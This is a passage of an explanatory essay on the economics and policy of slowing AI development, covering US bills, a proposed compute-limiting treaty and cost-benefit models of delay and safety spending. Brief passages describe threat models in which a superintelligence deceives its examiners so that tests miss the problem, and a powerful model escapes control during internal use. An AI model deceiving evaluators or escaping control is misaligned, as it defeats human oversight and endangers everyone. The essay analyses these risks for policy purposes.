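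Vredenburgh adds that some dangers come from the way AI spreads through society rather than from any particular system. She compares them to a financial crisis. Before the 2008 crash, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves, and the financial system coped with each shock until it had become too fragile. Governments might likewise come to depend on AI in the economy, the armed forces and politics without noticing that these systems could fail together. Approving models one at a time would not reveal this risk. Central banks now run stress tests to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh thinks governments need similar ways of measuring society's exposure to AI.

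She expects politicians to take the narrow view, as they often have with climate change. Cappelen and his co-authors thought that an accident was more likely to bring about a ban than careful reflection was. Vredenburgh points out that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using the accident's victims as a means to protect everyone else. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change people's minds without being the catastrophe itself.

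### From pre-release approval to a treaty

Most proposals before the US Congress fall far short of a moratorium. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", and Senator Josh Hawley had his own safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on any of them. The same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking them to set binding federal safety standards, require independent evaluations of advanced models, and avoid weakening state laws. The Future of Life Institute signed the letter, although its own statement calls for a ban on superintelligence.

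By early December, three more detailed bills were under discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the treaty and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes that draft as much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act.

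| Proposal | Main features | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Weaker rules than the earlier FRONTIER Act | Very little |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Delays models that the government blocks |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Delays every advanced model by the length of the review |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government testing before a company uses a model, even internally; possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Delays use, and could slow development itself |
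| Treaty of November 2025 | Worldwide ban on the largest training runs and on some research | Halts progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades |

The harm from delay varies greatly between these proposals. The MONITOR Act would postpone the benefits of a new model by weeks or months, depending on how long approval took. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law, so the extra delay compared with present practice might be small. Developers could continue training while they waited, so they need not lose their lead, and there need not be a sudden jump later. The fear of an endless pause applies only if the regulator demands proof of safety that no company can supply.

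Castro and McLaughlin objected to approval requirements as well as bans. They called such requirements "Mother may I?" regulation and argued that they slow innovation, burden small companies, and suit AI badly because developers may change a system often and need a new approval each time. The first two complaints are weaker against the current bills, which deal only with advanced models. The third is a serious practical problem, but legislators could reduce it by requiring a new review only when a model becomes substantially more capable. Castro and McLaughlin's exception for potentially catastrophic technologies also makes it hard for them to reject approval requirements in principle.

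However, a low cost is not enough to justify a rule. Requiring approval before release does not prevent a model from causing harm inside the company that built it. The SAFE AI Act would address this gap by placing government evaluators in AI companies to test models before internal use. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. These powers come closest to Vredenburgh's wider view, because they concern the course of development rather than a single release. Their costs could also be much higher, since a strict limit on capability growth would amount to a partial moratorium in one country, and rivals abroad could catch up.

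Weak rules can carry risks too. Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could prevent Congress from adopting something stronger. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. The White House has acted faster but more narrowly, giving leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

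The treaty is a different kind of proposal. It would prohibit training any model with more than 10^24 operations of total computation, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Every objection in this section carries some weight against the treaty, except the objection that only one country would stop.

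Scher and colleagues reply that governments already accept strict controls on dangers hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent chance of extinction, as in the nuclear industry. That is a good argument for treating AI at least as strictly as a reactor. But nuclear regulators normally license reactors instead of forbidding them, so the comparison supports compulsory approval more directly than a halt. Supporters of a halt have to show that no licensing system could make superintelligence safe enough. Scher and colleagues believe this because nobody, including any regulator, knows how to make a superintelligence share human values. If they are right, tests would reveal the problem only in systems that could not deceive their examiners, so a licence would offer little protection.

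## What do cost-benefit calculations say about slowing AI?

Even a slight reduction in the chance of human extinction would be worth a great deal of money. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million for each expected death prevented, the lives of 340 million Americans come to about $4,830 trillion. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth about $4.8 trillion:

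340 million × $14.2 million × 0.001 ≈ $4.8 trillion

A rounder value of $12 million gives about $4 trillion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts American output at about $85,000 a person, so $4.8 trillion is about a sixth of a year's output. The same reduction is worth $14,200 per person. A policy that cost every American $1,000 would break even if it cut the risk by 0.007 percentage points, or 1 in 14,200.

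The $14.2 million comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, so it is a reasonable guide to reductions of a fraction of a percentage point but may not hold for larger ones. At that rate, removing a 10 per cent chance of death would be worth $1.42 million to each person, which is nearly 17 years of output per person and more than most people could ever pay. Yet hardly anyone would accept certain death for $14.2 million.

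Extinction is also worse than 340 million separate deaths. People who take a risk with their own lives usually expect their children and friends to survive them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) suggests that people may therefore accept a higher risk of their own death than of human extinction. The calculation leaves out this difference, future generations, and everyone outside the United States, so it probably understates the value of preventing extinction.

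### What a delay costs in lives

Delaying advanced AI would also lead to deaths if that AI would cure diseases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. If advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay saves lives on balance among people now alive only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. This holds even if the cures come some time after the AI, because a year's delay to the AI would still postpone them by a year.

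The assumption that AI would prevent every death is generous. If it prevented only a tenth of them, a 0.08-point cut in risk would be enough to justify a year's delay. Even so, the deaths could easily matter more than the lost output. If the delay cost each American $10,000 in goods and services, a 0.07-point cut would make up for that loss.

The starting risk affects how demanding a 0.76-point cut is. The required cut shrinks a little as the risk rises, because people who die during the delay would have benefited from the AI only if it had turned out to be safe.

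| Chance of extinction without a delay | Cut needed from a year's delay | Share of the risk that the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.76 points | Impossible |
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 10% | 0.69 points | 7% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

If AI would prevent all deaths, a year's delay would not save enough of the people now alive to be justified at the superforecasters' median risk estimate of 0.38 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent, the delay is justified on the same basis as long as a year of safety work would remove at least a fourteenth of that risk.

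Long halts are harder to justify on this basis. At today's death rate, about 14 per cent of the people now alive would die within 20 years, and the true share would be higher because they would be ageing. So even if a 20-year halt made AI perfectly safe, it would reduce deaths among them only if the starting risk were above 14 per cent.

### How much should governments spend on safety?

Governments can fund safety research without delaying any cures, so spending is easier to justify than a halt. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together they imply a 17 per cent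 chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or about 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. Since not everyone would die, each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

At $14.2 million a life, removing even a hundredth of that risk would be worth about $480 billion to Americans now alive. Shulman and Thornley give future generations no weight because they think an argument based on everyone who might ever live would justify imposing extreme costs on the present generation, which voters would reject. Their conclusion depends most on the size of the risk in the coming decade. AI accounts for more than half of that risk, and they acknowledge that AI may be most dangerous after the decade ends.

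Jones asks what share of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk from AI, again counting only people now alive. The comparison that prompted the question was Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a 0.3 per cent risk of death. In the main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction ten years from now, and a life is worth $10 million. If a country spends x, the risk becomes:

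δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. Jones assumes money can remove at most half the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. In 10 million simulations with other inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

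The main result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points, at $10 million a life, is worth only $33,000. The model, at least in the March 2025 draft, seems to include only one year's lost consumption as the cost of ten years of spending. If the full cost is counted, the same inputs justify no spending, because a whole year's output of $85,000 a person would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, worth $25,000.

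With that correction, large programmes are justified only if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective. If the risk is 5 per cent and nothing else changes, the best policy is to spend about 8 per cent of GDP a year. If the risk stays at 1 per cent but spending a year's GDP would remove 99 per cent of the removable risk, the best policy is to spend about 2 per cent. Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, though the first few billion dollars would probably achieve far more per dollar than the last.

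### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for 10 per cent annual economic growth. He reports that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Bostrom notes that the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

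Growiec and Prettner show how sensitive. They compare a world that grows at 1.75 per cent a year with one in which AI takes over the economy and raises growth to 30 per cent, but may kill everyone at once. They value consumption C with a standard formula:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

The number θ plays the same part as Weitzman's η. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. If it is above 1, welfare can never exceed a ceiling of 1 ÷ (θ − 1). With future welfare discounted at 3 per cent a year, the largest acceptable chance of extinction is:

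- 45 per cent if θ is 1
- 0.28 per cent if θ is 1.5
- 0.001 per cent if θ is 2

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support, and conclude that almost no risk of extinction is acceptable. But their result also depends on how close people already are to the ceiling on welfare. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that today's multiple is about 47,000. In effect, they assume that a person who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If θ is 1.5, that person already has 99.5 per cent of the welfare that consumption can bring, so it would make little sense to risk much for the rest.

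The same assumption puts a very high value on life. With θ at 1.5, it implies that people would trade small amounts of money for safety as if a year of life were worth about 430 years of consumption. If a life with 40 years left is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, a year of life is worth only about 4.5 years of consumption. Lowering the multiple to 4.5 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 20 per cent when θ is 1.5, and from 0.001 per cent to about 10 per cent when θ is 2. The limit of 0.28 per cent therefore depends on valuing life almost a hundred times more highly than American agencies do, and the limit of 0.001 per cent on valuing it about 10,000 times more highly. The model also leaves out the deaths that AI might prevent, and counting them would raise the acceptable risk further.

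A lower discount rate makes a planner more willing to risk immediate extinction but less willing to accept certain extinction later. With θ at 1, a planner who discounts at 5 per cent accepts a 34 per cent chance of immediate extinction, while one who discounts at 1 per cent accepts 69 per cent, because most of the rewards of growth lie in the future. With θ at 1.5, the planner accepts growth followed by certain extinction only if humanity lasts at least 196 years at a discount rate of 3 per cent, or 613 years at 1 per cent.

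### How long should people now alive wait?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone now alive will otherwise die. In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if AI kept their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching AI at once, with a chance p of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if:

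(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 per cent. The comparison is with never launching, so it does not show that launching now is better than waiting for the risk to fall.

The fuller model allows them to wait. These are some of the best delays given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting:

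| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| A tenth | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Half | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

A short wait removes most of the danger if safety improves quickly, but waiting achieves nothing if safety does not improve at all. A discount rate of 3 per cent favours caution because it makes the centuries of extra life less valuable. At that rate, the best delay in the middle of the table rises from 8 months to 2.6 years, and never launching is best if the risk is 50 per cent and never falls.

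These results overstate how many people would die during a short delay. To match the 40 years that people have left on average, the model sets everyone's chance of dying each year at 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. Only 0.76 per cent of people die each year, because most people are fairly young. With the actual death rate, the best delay in the middle of the table rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still years rather than months.

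Bostrom also considers the case where researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent a year for five years after that. The best policy in this scenario is to build the system quickly but wait before releasing it, for about four months if the starting risk is 5 per cent and 1.3 years if it is 20 per cent. Medical progress made without AI would lengthen the wait. If ordinary medicine had already cut death rates to the level that AI promises, the best delay at a starting risk of 50 per cent would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such progress is.

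The paper also doesn't count future generations, whose interests Bostrom leaves for later work. The simplest way to include them is to maximise humanity's chance of surviving, as Damon Binder did in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). Ordinary deaths then don't affect the calculation, and the only reason to hurry is that something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year. Humanity should then wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1 per cent. If the other dangers are greater, it should launch sooner. Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few per cent could be rational.

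In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom expects older people to want AI sooner because they have less time to wait, but Haggstrom, at 58, fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65. They may disagree more about how large the risk is and how fast it would fall than about the value of present lives.

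### What does a month's pause achieve?

The timing models assume a rate of safety progress, whereas *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how a laboratory produces it. The laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model.

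The inputs come from the AI Futures Project: it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, and at full speed there is a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI for good during that time. Gan assumes that a year's pause at the start would cut this chance to 40 per cent.

The model adds up risk as cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of 1.386. The hazard that a short pause removes, per month, is:

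value of a month = mA − w

Here m is the proportion by which a month of safety research reduces later hazard, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard from running the current model for another month. At the start, mA − w is (0.086 × 1.386) − 0.002 = 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. The value then falls and is negative after about month 16, because by then the current model is very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

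Bostrom recommends pausing late, when the finished system is available to study, and assumes that the system does no harm before release. But Gan assumes that a powerful model can escape control while developers are still using it. The best time to pause also depends on when safety research is most productive. Gan finds that if its productivity triples over the 18 months and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time to begin a year-long pause is just after month 9.

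Slowing AI development is not enough to make it safer. If safety research achieves nothing, one rule that slows development by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous models. In another plan, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety for a year and then develops AI at the normal pace. By then its computing power has grown so much that development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research. Even if safety research is only about 70 per cent as productive as the main estimate assumes, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, not counting any deaths AI might have prevented.

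Few people share the 75 per cent estimate, but much of the case for a short early pause does not depend on it. A one-month pause must cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to make up for a month of deaths. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the first month's pause cuts a 5 per cent risk by 0.4 points and a 1 per cent risk by 0.08 points, so it is worthwhile in both cases. If safety research is a tenth as productive, the pause cuts a 5 per cent risk by only 0.03 points, which is too little. Over this range, the productivity of safety research matters as much as the size of the risk.

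Gan's model includes a rival only as a limit on how long a pause can last. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and pausing, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Suppose racing raises one country's chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent, and winning safely is worth 1. Racing is then worth (0.85 × 0.9) − 0.15C, where C is how bad a catastrophe would be, and pausing is worth 0.5. The country should pause if a catastrophe is more than about 1.8 times as bad as winning is good. This assumes the rival pauses too. If the rival races, a country that pauses may still suffer the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues find that when the two countries are almost level, fear of losing can lead both to race even though both expect it to end badly.

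### Why do the models disagree?

| Model | Main inputs | Verdict | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century; Americans now alive | Spend much more on prevention | Size of the risk in the next decade |
| Jones | 1% risk, half of it removable; $10 million a life | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year, or nothing once the full cost is counted | How much risk money removes |
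| Growiec and Prettner | Growth of 30% instead of 1.75%; 3% discount rate | Accept a risk of at most 45%, 0.28% or 0.001%, depending on θ | Value of extra consumption compared with life |
| Bostrom | 40 years of life without AI, 1,400 with it; people now alive | Usually launch at once or within a few years | Speed of safety progress, and the death rate |
| Gan | 75% risk at full speed, 40% after a year's pause | Pause early, and not after about month 16 | Productivity of safety research |
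| Roussel and colleagues | Two countries; 15% risk from racing | Pause if a catastrophe would be bad enough | Cost of a catastrophe compared with the gain from winning |

Different estimates of the risk explain only some of the disagreement. Suppose everyone agreed that launching AI now has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that a year's delay would cut this to 4 per cent. At today's death rate, the delay is worthwhile because it cuts the risk by 1 percentage point and needs to cut it by only 0.72. In Bostrom's model without discounting, the delay would need to cut the risk by about 2.3 points, so launching at once would be better. The results differ only because the model uses a higher death rate.

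For someone who wants above all to protect future generations, the delay is clearly right, because it cuts the risk by 1 point, ten times the 0.1 per cent yearly risk from other dangers. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the answer depends on θ. If θ is 1, the planner narrowly prefers to launch now, because losing a year of growth is slightly worse than an extra point of risk. If θ is 1.5, the planner would refuse to launch at a risk of either 5 or 4 per cent.

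These disagreements are partly about values, so better forecasts would not end them. Forecasts cannot establish how much future people should count, or how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone rich. The death rate is a factual matter, so modellers can correct the figure they use for it.

### Which conclusions hold across a wide range of probabilities?

Modest spending on AI safety is worthwhile by the estimates of almost anyone who takes the risk seriously at all. Counting only the benefits to Americans now alive, a $10 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 480,000. If the risk is 0.38 per cent, the programme needs to remove only about 1/1,800 of it. The spending isn't worthwhile for someone who puts the risk below 1 in 480,000 or thinks the research would be useless.

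A delay of a few weeks for testing is also easy to justify over most of the range. To be worthwhile, a month's delay has to remove about 1 per cent of the risk if the risk is 5 per cent, or about 17 per cent of it if the risk is 0.38 per cent. A month of serious testing should easily achieve the first reduction but might not achieve the second.

A halt of several decades is worthwhile only for people who put the risk well above 14 per cent, give substantial weight to future generations, or expect AI to prevent far fewer deaths than its supporters hope. Each position has reasonable defenders, but the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent is not enough by itself to justify such a halt.

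Launching as fast as possible, regardless of the risk, is no better supported. Even in Bostrom's model, which overstates the harm of a short delay, waiting is better when the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year. Immediate launch is best only if the risk is already low or waiting would hardly reduce it.

If the main input to a calculation is disputed, a result such as "wait 2.6 years" is no more reliable than the guess used for that input. The break-even points are more useful because people can compare them with their own beliefs. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent but, for the sake of people alive today, opposes a one-year delay has to argue that the delay would remove less than 7 per cent of that risk. A supporter of the delay who puts the risk at 0.38 per cent has to appeal to future generations or doubt that AI would save many lives.

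An official has to weigh all the plausible estimates, not just pick the most likely one. If 0.38 per cent and 10 per cent seem equally plausible, the expected risk is about 5 per cent, so the higher estimate largely determines the answer even if it is probably wrong. The result is therefore sensitive to how much weight the official gives to alarming estimates, and evidence about extinction itself is unlikely to settle what that weight should be.

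Evidence about what a delay achieves may be easier to collect. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. Developers could start by recording how many serious faults they find in each extra month of testing, and how many of the repairs still work in the next model. If they found few new faults, or the repairs did not last, the case for a longer pause would be weaker, however high or low the estimated risk.
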